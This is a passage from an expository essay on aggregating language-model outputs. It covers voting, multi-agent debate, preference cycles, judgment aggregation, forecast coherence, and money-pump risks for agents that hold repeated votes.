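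The vote still beat 11 of the 15 models and scored almost ten points above their average. Voting is a reasonable choice for someone who doesn't know which model is best, but here a small test on Colombian law would have been more useful than 14 additional models.

On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, which Manrique and colleagues take as a sign that the models collectively know the answers. This is weak evidence, because if 15 models guessed at random on four-option questions, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time.

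### Different models or more samples

Mixing models can still be better than sampling one model repeatedly. In *Wisdom of the Machines*, a paper at the AAMAS conference on multi-agent systems, Talebirad, Parsaee and colleagues (2026) had three older models estimate people's weights, the masses of small objects and the prices of products from photographs, with 100 images for each task. For the weights and masses, they asked each model 15 times at each of five temperatures.

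Repeated sampling improved a single model's estimates only slightly. Taking the median of one temperature-zero answer from each of the three models improved them more, and it needed only three answers instead of hundreds of samples. On average, the median was more accurate than 68% of individual estimates. In one example, two models guessed a person's weight too low and the third guessed too high, so the median was closer than any model's own estimate. More samples from one model would only have converged on that model's biased estimate.

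Mixing models helps more with numerical estimates, because errors in opposite directions cancel. But on a multiple-choice question, models that share a misconception choose the same wrong option. Different models' errors are probably still less alike than those of copies of one model. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, two judges whose training differed only in its random seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 across different models.

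As with pooled prompts, combining the preferences of different models can produce a cycle that none of the models has on its own. The differences that help cancel errors can therefore also make the combined preferences incoherent.

Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, avoid cycles by fitting one set of utilities to the comparisons of a whole panel. They change the Bradley–Terry formula so that judge k chooses A over B with probability

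1 / (1 + exp((u(B) − u(A)) / σ_k)),

where a larger σ_k means that the judge responds less to differences in utility and so has less influence on the ranking. The method estimates the utilities and each σ_k together, without human labels. It ranked texts more accurately than averaging the judges' probabilities, and the judges it rated as reliable tended to have fewer cycles. However, if most of the judges share a bias, the method may treat an unbiased judge as the unreliable one.

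### How debate works

In a debate, the models' answers are no longer independent, because each model sees what the others wrote. The usual procedure comes from Yilun Du and colleagues' 2023 paper *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*.

1. Several agents, often copies of one model, answer a question separately.
2. Each agent reads the other agents' answers and reasoning.
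3. Each agent writes a revised answer. Steps 2 and 3 may repeat for several rounds.
4. The system combines the final answers, usually by a vote.

The last step, making the final decision, has received less attention than the others. Zhao, Wang and Peng reviewed 52 multi-agent systems in *An Electoral Approach to Diversify LLM-based Multi-Agent Collective Decision-Making* (2024) and found that most either let one agent decide or took a plurality vote. A debate that ends in a plurality vote can be menu-dependent for the same reasons as any other plurality vote.

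*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) tests how much the discussion adds by comparing debates among five agents with a vote on their first answers. The table shows average accuracy on seven benchmarks when every agent sees every answer.

| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote on first answers, no debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Debate, two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
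| Debate, five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |

Voting alone raised the average score more than debate did, since discussion lowered the average for both models. For Qwen's two-round debates, almost all of the drop came from an arithmetic test on which the vote scored 99% and debate 76%. The averages over the other six benchmarks were within 0.2 points, although the vote scored higher on GSM8K, 94.0% to 88.7%, and debate scored one to three points higher on four of the rest. A larger Qwen model was tested on two benchmarks, and the two methods scored nearly the same on both. These are small models from 2024, so the result may not hold for current ones.

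### Why discussion may not raise accuracy

Choi and colleagues explain their results with a simple model of how agents change their minds. Each agent gives every possible answer a weight, and its chance of choosing an answer is proportional to that weight. In each round, it adds one to an answer's weight for every agent that gave that answer, counting itself. Suppose the weights add up to S, and a share p of this total is on the right answer. If the agent sees n answers and c of them are right, its new chance of being right is

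(S·p + c) / (S + n).

If the agents whose answers it sees are also right with probability p on average, the expected value of c is n·p, and the formula gives p again. For example, an agent with six of its ten units of weight on the right answer is right 60% of the time. On average it sees three right answers out of five, which leaves its chance at 9/15, or 60%. If it sees five right answers, the chance rises to 73%, and if it sees only one, it falls to 47%. A single debate can raise or lower the agent's chance of being right, but the expected change is zero, which makes the process a martingale.

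This result is about the average agent's accuracy, and the final vote can become less accurate even if the average agent doesn't. If five independent agents are each right 60% of the time, their majority vote is right 68% of the time. If discussion leads them all to the same answer without changing their average accuracy, the vote is right only 60% of the time. This could explain why the debates with more rounds scored lower in the table.

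The argument assumes that agents count answers and ignore the reasons for them, so a right answer is no more persuasive than a wrong one. It also assumes that each agent starts out about as accurate as the agents it hears from, which is plausible for copies of one model. Choi and colleagues prove a similar result for the average of a mixed group.

Debate can help if right answers are more persuasive than wrong ones. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that expected accuracy rises if agents report their confidence, give more weight to confident answers, and are more confident when they are right. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) proves that it also rises for agents trained to criticise answers, as long as their criticism favours the truth. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) describes a rival theory by Hu and colleagues, in which debate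 can beat a majority vote because one response that strongly fits the truth makes correct answers more likely in the next round.

To test how much persuasion matters, Choi and colleagues never let an agent abandon a right answer. Qwen's average rose to 83% after five rounds, but this method requires knowing which answers are right. They also tried two changes that don't require this knowledge. In one, agents kept any answer that matched the majority, and in the other, they sometimes adopted the majority answer. Both changes improved the debates, but neither raised the average above that of the plain vote.

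### Evidence since 2025

Debate usually takes more compute than a vote with the same number of agents, so a fair comparison gives both the same amount. In *PACE* (2026), debate scored 56.7% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, using about 19,600 tokens per question. A vote over 16 separate samples scored 58.1% with about 14,000 tokens. The difference in accuracy was within the margin of error. However, all agents agreed on a wrong answer at the end of the debate for 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent samples. Unanimous agreement is therefore much weaker evidence that an answer is correct when it follows a debate.

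Debate did better than voting when each agent saw only part of the evidence. It scored 18.2%, while votes among agents with the same partial views reached at most 10.9%. In a debate, agents can tell one another about evidence the others haven't seen, which they can't do by voting. But a single agent that saw all the evidence scored 92.5% with only 777 tokens, so sharing the documents is far better than debating them where possible.

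Other results are more favourable to debate. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that small models averaged 56.3% on four benchmarks with debate and a final vote, compared with 53.2% for self-consistency. Debate did better on all three mathematics benchmarks and slightly worse on general knowledge. This fits the theory, since a reader can often check a step in a calculation but can't check a remembered fact.

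Yang and colleagues also replaced the final vote with a judge that finds where the agents' reasoning diverges and compares their arguments at those points. This raised the average to 59.9%, so the written debates contained useful information that counting answers had discarded. *When Debate Helps* (2026) reports that debate gained more on problems where the agents' first answers included more correct proposals. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026), however, found that debate had only a slight advantage over voting on average, with many gains and losses cancelling out.

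### What debate does to preferences

Accuracy tests don't show whether debate makes a system's preferences more coherent. If discussion brings all the agents to the same ranking, majority votes can't form a cycle. This is true whether the agents found good reasons for that ranking or simply conformed.

Conformity can also make each agent's preferences incoherent if the agents discuss one pair of options at a time. Suppose three agents start with the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB. On each pair, two of them outvote the third. If the third gives in each time, all three end up preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Before the debate, only the majority preferences contained this cycle. A developer who wants a ranking should therefore have the agents debate whole rankings.

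*Nature and statistics of majority rankings in a dynamical model* (2007) simulated voters who each adjusted their ranking to the majority view among voters with similar rankings. When voters considered only very similar rankings, majority cycles were as common as without any discussion. When they considered a wider range, a coherent majority ranking became much more likely, especially with many options, but fewer distinct rankings survived.

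Agents could also avoid cycles without agreeing on which option is best. In the earlier example of a persistent cough, some samples preferred to wait and others to go to hospital, but they all treated the question as one of how cautious to be. If debate leads agents to agree on what a question is about in this way, their rankings should become single-peaked, which rules out majority cycles. Political theorists call this kind of agreement meta-agreement.

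There is some evidence for this in people. *Deliberation, single-peakedness, and the possibility of meaningful democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) reports the first empirical test. It used Deliberative Polls, which survey a group of citizens before and after they study and discuss an issue. Preferences came closer to single-peakedness after deliberation, and greater agreement did not fully explain this. The change was larger on less prominent issues and among participants who seemed to have deliberated more effectively. This fits the idea that discussion gives people a shared way to think about an unfamiliar question, which they may already have for a prominent one.

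Deliberation doesn't guarantee coherence even among rational participants. Rafiee Rad and Roy (2021), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, simulated participants who revised their rankings after hearing one another. Discussion tended to bring the rankings closer to a form of single-peakedness that allows ties at the top. But when participants were strongly biased towards their own opinions, discussion tended to create incoherent group preferences instead of removing them. These results didn't depend on whether the participants reached meta-agreement.

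No published study seems to have tested whether debate makes the rankings of language-model agents more single-peaked or their majorities less cyclic. The closest is *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), which simulated a real 2017 deliberative poll on whether South Korea should finish building two nuclear reactors. For each model tested, the study created 498 agents from participants' survey records. The agents reproduced neither the participants' initial opinions nor how those opinions changed. Debate also didn't consistently match the real results better than letting each agent reflect alone. Since the poll offered only two options, it couldn't have revealed a cycle.

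A direct test would need at least three options and each agent's full ranking before and after the debate. It would also need a control group of agents that reconsider alone, as in the reactor study, to separate the effect of hearing other agents from the effect of thinking again. Finally, it would need to check whether the agents still had different favourites after the debate. If they all ended up with the same ranking, it would be single-peaked on some line, but the agreement could come from conformity rather than a shared view of what is at stake.

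## Votes about facts and votes about preferences

Suppose 55 of 100 samples pick option A and 45 pick option B. If one option is in fact better, and each sample independently has a 60% chance of picking it, this split is about 58 times as likely when A is better as when B is. If neither is better as a matter of fact, as with two jokes, the split shows only that slightly more samples picked A.

*Optimal Group Decisions* (Young, 1994) uses this calculation to contrast two views of votes. The eighteenth-century founders of voting theory treated votes as fallible judgments about a correct answer, and wanted the rule most likely to find it. Most modern social choice theorists think votes express preferences or values, and look for a fair compromise.

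A rule can do well by one standard and badly by the other. Suppose two of five voters are right 90% of the time and the other three 60% of the time, all independently. If the aim is to find the truth, the best rule gives each voter a weight of log(p/(1 − p)), where p is that voter's accuracy. Each of the two better voters then counts about 5.4 times as much as each of the others, and the group is right 92.7% of the time. With equal votes, the group is right only 87.7% of the time, less often than either of the better voters alone.

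Votes about preferences can't be weighted by accuracy, so treating voters equally becomes an aim in itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Kenneth May's 1952 theorem that, for choices between two options, majority rule is the only rule that accepts every combination of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and lets any added support break a tie. The people whose values the samples reflect may have a claim to fair treatment, though the samples themselves do not. When a developer mixes samples from several models or prompts, the weights on a factual question should depend on accuracy. On a question of value, the weights determine whose values the system represents.

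### The most likely order

Young illustrates the factual reading with an example from Condorcet, in which 60 voters compare three options. Young supposes the options are ways to reduce crime: hiring more police (A), longer prison sentences (B) and training for ex-convicts (C). The majorities form a cycle, with 33 votes for A over B, 42 for B over C and 35 for C over A. If the question is which policy reduces crime most per dollar, there is a correct order, so at least one of these majorities is wrong.

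Condorcet assumed that every voter has the same chance p, above one half, of judging any pair correctly, and that all these judgments are independent. If s of the M pairwise votes agree with the correct order, the probability of the votes is

p^s · (1 − p)^(M − s).

This is largest for the order that agrees with the most votes, the one Kemeny's rule returns. In the example, BCA agrees with 104 of the 180 votes and ABC with 100. If p is 0.6 and all six orders were equally likely beforehand, BCA has about an 82% chance of being correct and ABC about 16%.

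The most likely order doesn't always start with the option most likely to be best. *Condorcet's Theory of Voting* (Young, 1988) shows that Borda's rule sometimes identifies the best option more reliably. Suppose the counts in an earlier section's example came from 75 separate comparisons with Condorcet's kind of noise. A beat B by 15 to 10, B beat C by 19 to 6, and C beat A by 14 to 11. Kemeny's rule returned ABC, and Borda's returned BAC.

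| Chance that a comparison is right | A is best | B is best | C is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 63% | 36% | 1% |
| 52% | 37% | 42% | 21% |

ABC is the most likely order in both rows. In the second row, though, the two orders that start with B are together more likely than the two that start with A. *A Maximum Likelihood Approach For Selecting Sets of Alternatives* (2012) summarises Young's general result that Kemeny's rule finds the most likely order at any noise level, and that Borda's winner is the option most likely to be best when the noise is high enough.

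Even a Condorcet winner may not be the option most likely to be best. If three samples rank the options ABC and two rank them BCA, A beats both of the others. But if each comparison is right only 55% of the time, B has a 44% chance of being the best option, compared with 40% for A, because all five samples put B above C.

### When a cycle is a mistake

Condorcet's assumptions fit language models only loosely. Judges make more mistakes when two answers are similar in quality, so p is not the same for every pair. If the errors follow the Bradley–Terry formula instead, the most likely order in the 75-comparison example is BAC, as the earlier fit showed. The best way to remove noise therefore depends on how the errors arise, even when a correct order certainly exists.

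The assumption that p is above one half for every pair matters most. If it is true, each majority becomes correct as the number of votes grows, as in Condorcet's jury theorem, and the cycle disappears. If a cycle about city populations persists after thousands of samples, the model is usually wrong about at least one pair. Reversing the weakest majority is then only a guess, because the model may be most consistent about the pair it gets wrong. Looking up the populations would help more than collecting more votes.

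A persistent cycle in preferences need not come from a mistake. Suppose the three crime policies differ in cost, severity and speed, and the samples are split evenly among the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB because each ranking reflects different priorities among these features. Reversing any one of the majorities would go against two thirds of the samples on that pair. Since the majorities are all the same size, the counts can't settle which one to reverse, and someone has to decide which priorities should prevail.

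Young also defends Kemeny's rule as a compromise between values, because the ranking it returns is a kind of median of the samples' rankings. Removing options from the top or bottom of that ranking never changes the order of the rest, but removing one from the middle can reverse the order of its neighbours. The rule still produces a tie when the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB are equally common.

### Three consistent samples, one inconsistent vote

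Majority votes on factual questions can conflict even when no ranking is involved. Suppose a shop owes a refund if and only if a parcel was late (P) and the customer paid for guaranteed delivery (Q). Three samples generated from the same messy correspondence each contain a judgment on both conditions.

| | P: late | Q: guaranteed | P and Q: refund due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample 1 | True | True | True |
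| Sample 2 | True | False | False |
| Sample 3 | False | True | False |
| Majority | True | True | False |

Each sample is consistent, but the majority accepts both conditions and rejects the refund that follows from them. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars had already noticed it in courts with several judges.

Condorcet's cycle has the same pattern, with "A is better than B", "B is better than C" and "A is better than C" in place of the three statements. Two statements that each have a majority can't contradict each other, because at least one sample accepts both, but three majorities need not have a sample in common. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, majority votes can be inconsistent exactly when the questions involve a set of three or more statements that can't all be true together but could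 be if any one were dropped.

List and Pettit prove that the trouble isn't specific to majority voting. They consider rules that meet three conditions.

- The rule accepts every combination of individually consistent and complete judgments.
- It treats all voters alike.
- Its verdict on each statement depends only on the votes on that statement, and in the same way for every statement.

If the questions include P, Q and "P and Q", no such rule can always give a verdict on every statement, avoid contradictions and also accept whatever follows from the statements it has accepted. For example, if the threshold is raised so that the system accepts only what more than two thirds of the samples support, it never contradicts itself on these three questions, but in the refund case it reaches no verdict on any of them.

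Most practical solutions give up the third condition by treating some statements differently from others. A system can take votes on the premises, P and Q, and derive the conclusion from the results, which gives the customer a refund. Or it can take a vote only on the conclusion, which denies the refund without establishing which premise failed.

### Voting on steps or on final answers

Self-consistency counts final answers and discards the reasoning, so it is a vote on conclusions. A system could instead take a vote on each step and work out the answer from the accepted steps. The next table compares the two methods with 25 samples. Each sample judges P and Q independently, is right about each 70% of the time, and draws the conclusion that follows from its own judgments.

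| Truth | Right verdict on the refund, voting on P and Q | Right verdict on the refund, voting on the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Both are true | 97% | 46% |
| Only one is true | 98% | 99.9% |
| Neither is true | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

When both conditions are true, a sample accepts both only 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7), so with enough samples, a vote on the conclusion would always refuse the refund. Longer arguments make this worse. With ten steps that are each right 93% of the time, only 48% of samples get every step right. A vote on final answers can still succeed if faulty solutions end in many different answers, but a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so wrong votes cannot be split.

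Voting on steps is harder to arrange. One solution may use algebra while another counts cases, so they share few steps. Someone also has to decide which statements are the premises, and List and Pettit point out that one person's premise may be another's conclusion. For example, a reader who is sure that no refund is due could reasonably infer that one of the conditions failed.

Voting on premises can even produce a decision that every voter rejects. List and Pettit imagine three employees deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They should buy it if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee doubts a different condition, so every condition wins a two-to-one majority, but all three employees oppose the purchase. If all the conditions were factual, the purchase might still be the right decision, because each majority could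 be correct. But whether the loss is bearable depends partly on what the employees value, so overruling all of them is harder to justify.

### Averaging probabilities

Answers to linked questions are easier to combine coherently when samples give probabilities instead of verdicts. A coherent forecast about P and Q divides 100% among four cases: both are true, only P is, only Q is, or neither is. The probability of P is the sum of the first two cases. An average of several coherent forecasts also divides 100% among the four cases, and its probability for P is still the sum of the first two. Linear averaging therefore keeps coherent forecasts coherent, as long as each sample's weight stays the same across questions.

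If the three samples in the refund case are certain of their judgments, the averages are 67% for P, 67% for Q and 33% for their conjunction. These averages are consistent because they amount to giving each sample's view a probability of one third. If the system then accepts every statement above 50%, it accepts P and Q but rejects their conjunction, which recreates the dilemma. It can avoid this by using the probabilities to calculate the expected cost of paying or refusing the refund.

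Other pooling methods lack this guarantee when the system applies them to each question separately. The medians in the refund case are 100%, 100% and 0%. Averaging log-odds can fail too. If one forecast gives three election candidates 80%, 10% and 10%, and another gives them 10%, 80% and 10%, the pooled figures are 40%, 40% and 10%, which add up to only 90%.

Linear averaging has its own drawback. It can make two events dependent even when they are independent in every sample. Suppose one sample gives P and Q a 90% chance each, another gives them 10% each, and the events are independent in both samples. The probability that P and Q are both true is then 81% in the first sample and 1% in the second. The averages are 50% for P, 50% for Q and 41% for the two together, where independence would require 25%. The result is coherent, and it makes sense if only one of the samples is well informed,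 because learning that P is true would then favour the sample that gave it 90%.

### How coherent model forecasts are

Averaging samples is guaranteed to give coherent forecasts only if each sample's own forecasts are coherent. Forecasting systems often ask each question in a separate session, so no single sample covers all the linked questions.

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues tested language models' forecasts with ten logical checks, including one that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed that check in more than half of cases. A failure was an error at least as bad as giving an event 50% and its opposite 60%. Models with more consistent forecasts tended to be more accurate, but adjusting a model's forecasts to pass one check didn't reliably improve its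 accuracy or its results on other checks. Answering 50% to every question would pass several of the checks and requires no knowledge of the events.

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) measured incoherence by the profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against a model's forecasts. In one example, a model gave a 40% chance that a stock return would fall in one range, a 38.33% chance for the next range, and an 81.67% chance for the two combined. Betting on the two separate ranges and against the combined one makes a profit whatever the return. Across 15 models, the average guaranteed profit ranged from about 0.2% to 20% of the amount staked, while accuracy varied much less. The profit rose when the questions linked two stocks or several days, and irrelevant details in the prompt could increase it tenfold.

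By contrast, *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most models already handle mutually exclusive and nested events reliably. Differences in prompting may partly explain the disagreement, given how sensitive coherence was to the prompt in Andrews and Sarkar's experiments.

Averaging repeated forecasts helps, but it doesn't make them fully coherent. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tested several remedies on a forecaster that combined GPT-5.1 with web search. In the next table, forecast error is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome. A sum violation occurs when exactly one of several outcomes must happen but their probabilities don't add up to 100%. An order violation occurs when an event gets a lower probability than another event that implies it.

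| Remedy | Forecast error | Sum violations | Order violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging ten runs | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Moving to the nearest consistent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| A trained model that reads the forecaster's reasoning | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |

The sum violations are squared errors, so averaging ten runs would have cut them by about 90% if they came only from independent random errors. It cut them by only 42%, which suggests that more than half of the original violation was systematic. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested whether seven leading models' probabilities fit together across related questions, and similarly found that persistent incoherence was specific to particular items and a sign of error.

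Moving to the nearest consistent forecasts resembles Kemeny's rule, because it changes the numbers as little as possible without identifying which one is wrong. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a forecaster that puts a candidate's chance of winning by at least one point at 40%, and by at least five points at 50%. The nearest consistent answer is 45% for both. If the true chances are 40% and 30%, this improves the second forecast but makes the first one, which was correct, wrong. The reasoning behind each forecast can help show which one to change. Without access to that reasoning, the trained model reduced the forecast error by only 2.7%.

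### Recommending a treatment

Many requests for advice involve both facts and preferences. Suppose a patient with back pain asks whether to have surgery or physiotherapy. The answer depends on how likely each treatment is to bring relief, which is a factual question, and on how much the patient minds having an operation, which is a preference.

A system can handle facts and preferences separately. Suppose the samples' forecasts average an 80% chance of relief from surgery and 60% from physiotherapy. If relief is worth 1 to the patient and the burden of surgery is b on the same scale, surgery is worth 0.8 − b and physiotherapy 0.6. Surgery is better if b is below 0.2, and the patient is the person to ask about b. With more treatments, each would still get a single number, so the recommendations couldn't form a cycle.

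A vote on the recommendation itself hides this. Suppose all the samples agree on the two chances of relief, but 70% of them assume that b is 0.1 and the rest assume 0.3. With many samples, the winning recommendation will be surgery for every patient, including those for whom b is 0.3.

### Telling the two cases apart

Young's test is whether voters share an objective and disagree only about how to achieve it. A developer can apply it by changing the prompt. If samples disagree about which treatment is "best" but agree about which is most likely to relieve pain within a year, the original disagreement was probably about objectives. If they still disagree, the developer can add clinical trial results to the prompt. A large increase in agreement would suggest that the disagreement was about facts. Adding irrelevant text of similar length would be a useful control, since any extra text might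 change the answers.

Asking each sample separately for its probabilities and its priorities, then comparing which vary more, also helps show whether the samples disagree about facts or preferences. The number of rankings in the samples is a poor guide, because Chawla and colleagues found signs of several rankings on factual tasks as well as moral ones. A cycle is also a poor guide, since both errors and conflicting values can produce one.

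Confusing factual disputes with differences in values can do harm. A system that treats a factual dispute about a drug's safe dose as a difference in values may offer the patient a dangerous dose as an option. If it treats a difference in values as noise, it may recommend an operation to someone who would rather live with the pain.

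## Repeated votes over a sequence of decisions

Many systems hold a new vote at every step. A purchasing agent, for example, might hold one contract on a user's behalf and vote on whether to switch to each new offer. If the majorities form a cycle, the system can pay for a series of changes and end up where it began.

### The money pump

Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) opens with an example of what philosophers call a money pump. A dean charges a job candidate $20 for every change of contract. The candidate pays to swap contract A for C, then C for B, then B for A, and ends up with the original contract and $60 less.

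A voting system can be exploited in the same way even if every sample has consistent preferences. In the first section's example, where the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB are equally likely, two thirds of the samples favour each of the candidate's three trades. Suppose the system holds A and puts each trade to a fresh vote of 25 samples, and the fee is too small to change any sample's choice. Each trade passes with probability 96%, so the system usually makes all three and ends up with A again. Refusals give little protection, because the seller can repeat the offer and get a new vote.

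The seller can raise the fee for a trade until only half of the samples still favour the trade. Gustafsson assumes that anyone who strictly prefers one option to another would pay at least some small fee for it. *Intransitive Preferences You Can’t Pump* replies that the smallest fee a seller can charge may be too high. The seller could try charging that fee with only a small probability, but arbitrarily small probabilities may be physically impossible to produce. This reply offers little protection to a system that makes large purchases and can pay in cents.

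### Looking ahead

A system given the whole series of offers in advance can avoid the simple pump. It predicts that it would accept the last trade, from B back to A. Accepting the second trade would therefore leave it with A minus the fees, which is worse than C, so it stops at C after one trade.

Gustafsson describes another series in which this foresight fails. The system holds A and gets up to three offers, and accepting any of them ends the series.

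1. Pay a small fee and keep A.
2. Swap A for B.
3. Swap A for C.

At the third offer, the majority would take C. The real choice at the second is therefore between B and C, and the majority would take B. The real choice at the first is then between B and A minus the fee, and the majority votes to pay the fee, so the system buys A, which it already had. Samples with the ranking ABC vote to pay because later votes would otherwise replace A with B, so their votes are sensible given how the others will vote.

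Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) say in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* that an earlier pump of this kind depended on the doubtful assumption that agents keep trusting their own future rationality even after acting irrationally. The three offers above don't require this assumption, because foresight recommends accepting the first one, which ends the series.

Gustafsson wants to show that cyclic preferences are irrational, so the agent in his money-pump arguments must know as much as the seller. A developer has reason to worry about the simple money pump too, because a system that sees one offer at a time loses money whether or not the loss shows that it is irrational.

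### Who sets the order of the votes

An outsider can also profit without charging fees, by choosing the order in which the system compares options. With the same three rankings, suppose the system votes on two options and then on the winner against the third. The last option usually wins, like the candidate that skips the first round of a knockout in an earlier section, so a supplier selling one of the three would want its product to come last. The last option wins 56% of the time with one fresh sample per vote and 92% with 25, so using more samples gives the supplier more control.

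The result can even be an option that every sample ranks below another. Adding an option D just below A in each ranking gives ADBC, BCAD and CADB. If the system starts with A and considers C, B and D in that order, C beats A, B beats C, and D beats B, each by two to one. The system ends up with D, although every sample prefers A. If D is A minus a fee, this is the same money pump as before.

Choosing the order at random takes control away from the supplier, but the result then depends on chance unless there is a Condorcet winner and the votes are large enough to identify it.

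### Switching back and forth near an even split

A system can also waste money when its preferences contain no cycle. Suppose 55% of samples prefer A to B, and a seller keeps offering, for a fee, to swap the option the system holds for the other one. A majority vote of 25 samples favours B 31% of the time, so the system pays to switch about 42 times in 100 offers. These switches result from sampling error, and the developer can reduce them by drawing more samples or by requiring a larger majority for a switch.

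The next table compares these remedies and shows how they affect trades in the cycle above, where two thirds of samples support each trade.

| Rule for switching | Switches per 100 offers when 55% prefer A to B | Chance of accepting each trade in the cycle |
|---|---|---|
| One sample | 50 | 67% |
| Majority of 25 | 42 | 96% |
| At least 18 of 25 | 1 | 37% |
| Majority of 1,001 | 0.15 | Nearly 100% |
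| At least 721 of 1,001 | 0 | Under 0.1% |

Taking more samples almost stops the random switching but makes the real cycle easier to exploit. Requiring a 72% share of 25 samples also stops most random switching, but about one offer in three still succeeds, so a patient seller can exploit the cycle. Preventing this takes both the higher threshold and enough samples to enforce it.

Longer loops of trades need a higher threshold to block them. If each sample follows a ranking, the triangle inequality from the section on pairwise voting implies that at least one trade in a loop of three has the support of at most two thirds of the samples. In a loop of k trades, the limit is 1 − 1/k, and any threshold above that blocks the loop in large votes. Blocking loops of up to 50 options would require a threshold above 98%. High thresholds also prevent good changes. In the last row of the table, a system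 that starts with B will keep it, although 55% of samples prefer A.

### Committing to a ranking

Another remedy is to store one full ranking and answer every later offer from it. Each trade the system pays for then moves it to a higher-ranked option, so it can never return to an earlier one. This works even if the samples are inconsistent.

Philosophers have debated a similar policy for people, called resolute choice: sticking to a plan even when one would now prefer to depart from it. Wlodek Rabinowicz, in *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), accepts that nobody can exploit a resolute chooser but argues that rationality doesn't require resoluteness, because rationality applies to each action separately. Gustafsson argues that it is irrational to choose against one's own preference at the moment of choice. He adds that if the agent escapes by changing its preferences, this only confirms that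 something was wrong with the old ones.

These objections matter less for software, which follows the stored ranking because it holds no new vote. But the conflict Gustafsson describes remains, because when majority preferences form a cycle, any stored ranking contradicts at least one of them.

New options are the main difficulty. If the system votes on a complete new ranking whenever an option arrives, it may store ABC one day and CAB the next. A seller could then supply new options to trigger new rankings and charge for the resulting trades. The system can avoid this by keeping the existing order and voting only on where to insert the new option. The latest ranking then agrees with all the earlier ones, so every trade the system has paid for was a move up the latest ranking. However, the ranking may depend on the order in which options arrived, and an early mistake stays in place. If the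 developer later reorders the list because a product has changed, the system may have good reason to pay to return to an option it once gave up.

### Relying on one scoring function

A fixed scoring function also prevents the pump if it scores each option with the fee included, for the reason given in the section on best-of-N reranking. It can score new options without reordering the old ones. But the system is then only as good as the function, which may depend on how the developer obtained it.

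Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested this with flights, apartments and hotel rooms. They gave six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, a description of a person's tastes. In some prompts, they asked for the most that person would pay for one item. In others, they named two items with their prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the person indifferent between them. If both kinds of answer come from one utility function measured in dollars, the price change must equal the difference between the two items' values, after adjusting for their prices.

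Ford and colleagues averaged 15 answers to each prompt, so most of the random variation cancelled out. The two methods still gave significantly different results in 42% to 88% of 48 comparisons, depending on the model. In 2% to 13%, they clearly favoured opposite offers. A developer who builds a scoring function from the single-item answers will therefore get a system that can't be money-pumped but sometimes contradicts the model's direct comparisons. The study collected no answers from people, so it can't show which of the model's answers are closer to what people want.

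### Requiring unanimity

The system could instead switch options only if every sample ranks the new one higher. With the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, no switch meets this condition, so the system keeps whichever option it has.

John Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) defends this kind of behaviour with the example of a committee choosing a pizza. One member wants pepperoni, the other wants mushrooms, and both must agree to any change. They would swap a plain pizza for one with either topping, and a pizza with either topping for one with both, but they would never swap one topping for the other. The committee's preferences are incomplete, because it neither prefers one of these toppings nor is indifferent between them. If it were indifferent, a small discount would persuade it to swap in either direction. No ordinary utility function describes this committee, yet a seller can't take its money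 through a cycle of swaps, because both members would have to prefer every swap.

This protection depends on two conditions that a system of samples may not meet. One is that the same rankings vote at every step. If five fresh samples vote each time, each trade in the cycle still passes 13% of the time, and a seller can keep asking. Drawing more samples for each vote reduces this risk but also blocks good trades. If 95% of samples favour a switch, 25 samples all agree only 28% of the time.

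Each sample also has to be consistent. In an earlier example, a model compared answers on three criteria and made the same circular choices every time. With that model, all 25 samples would approve every trade, so requiring unanimity would not stop the pump.

Elliott Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) argues that the theorems people usually cite don't settle whether a cleverer seller could exploit incomplete preferences. Savage, for example, proved that an agent's preferences satisfy certain axioms if and only if we can describe the agent as maximising expected utility. His theorem doesn't cover exploitation, so it can't show that an agent who violates the axioms will lose money.

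Gustafsson tries to supply the missing argument. Suppose an agent holds A and has no preference between A and B, even if one of them comes with a small fee. It gets four offers in turn: A minus a small fee, A minus a larger fee, B, and B minus a fee. Accepting one ends the series. At the last offer, the agent might accept B minus the fee, so a cautious agent would take B at the third. At the second offer, it might then accept A minus the larger fee, since it has no preference between that and B. To avoid this risk, it accepts the first offer and pays the smaller fee.

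A system that always keeps its current option unless support for a change is unanimous would refuse all four offers and keep A without paying. Gustafsson considers a similar policy of following a plan unless one prefers to depart from it. He accepts that this policy would block his argument if rationality required it, but he sees nothing irrational in departing from the plan when neither option is preferred. That may be a good reply about rational people, but a developer only needs the system to follow the policy and can ensure this in code.

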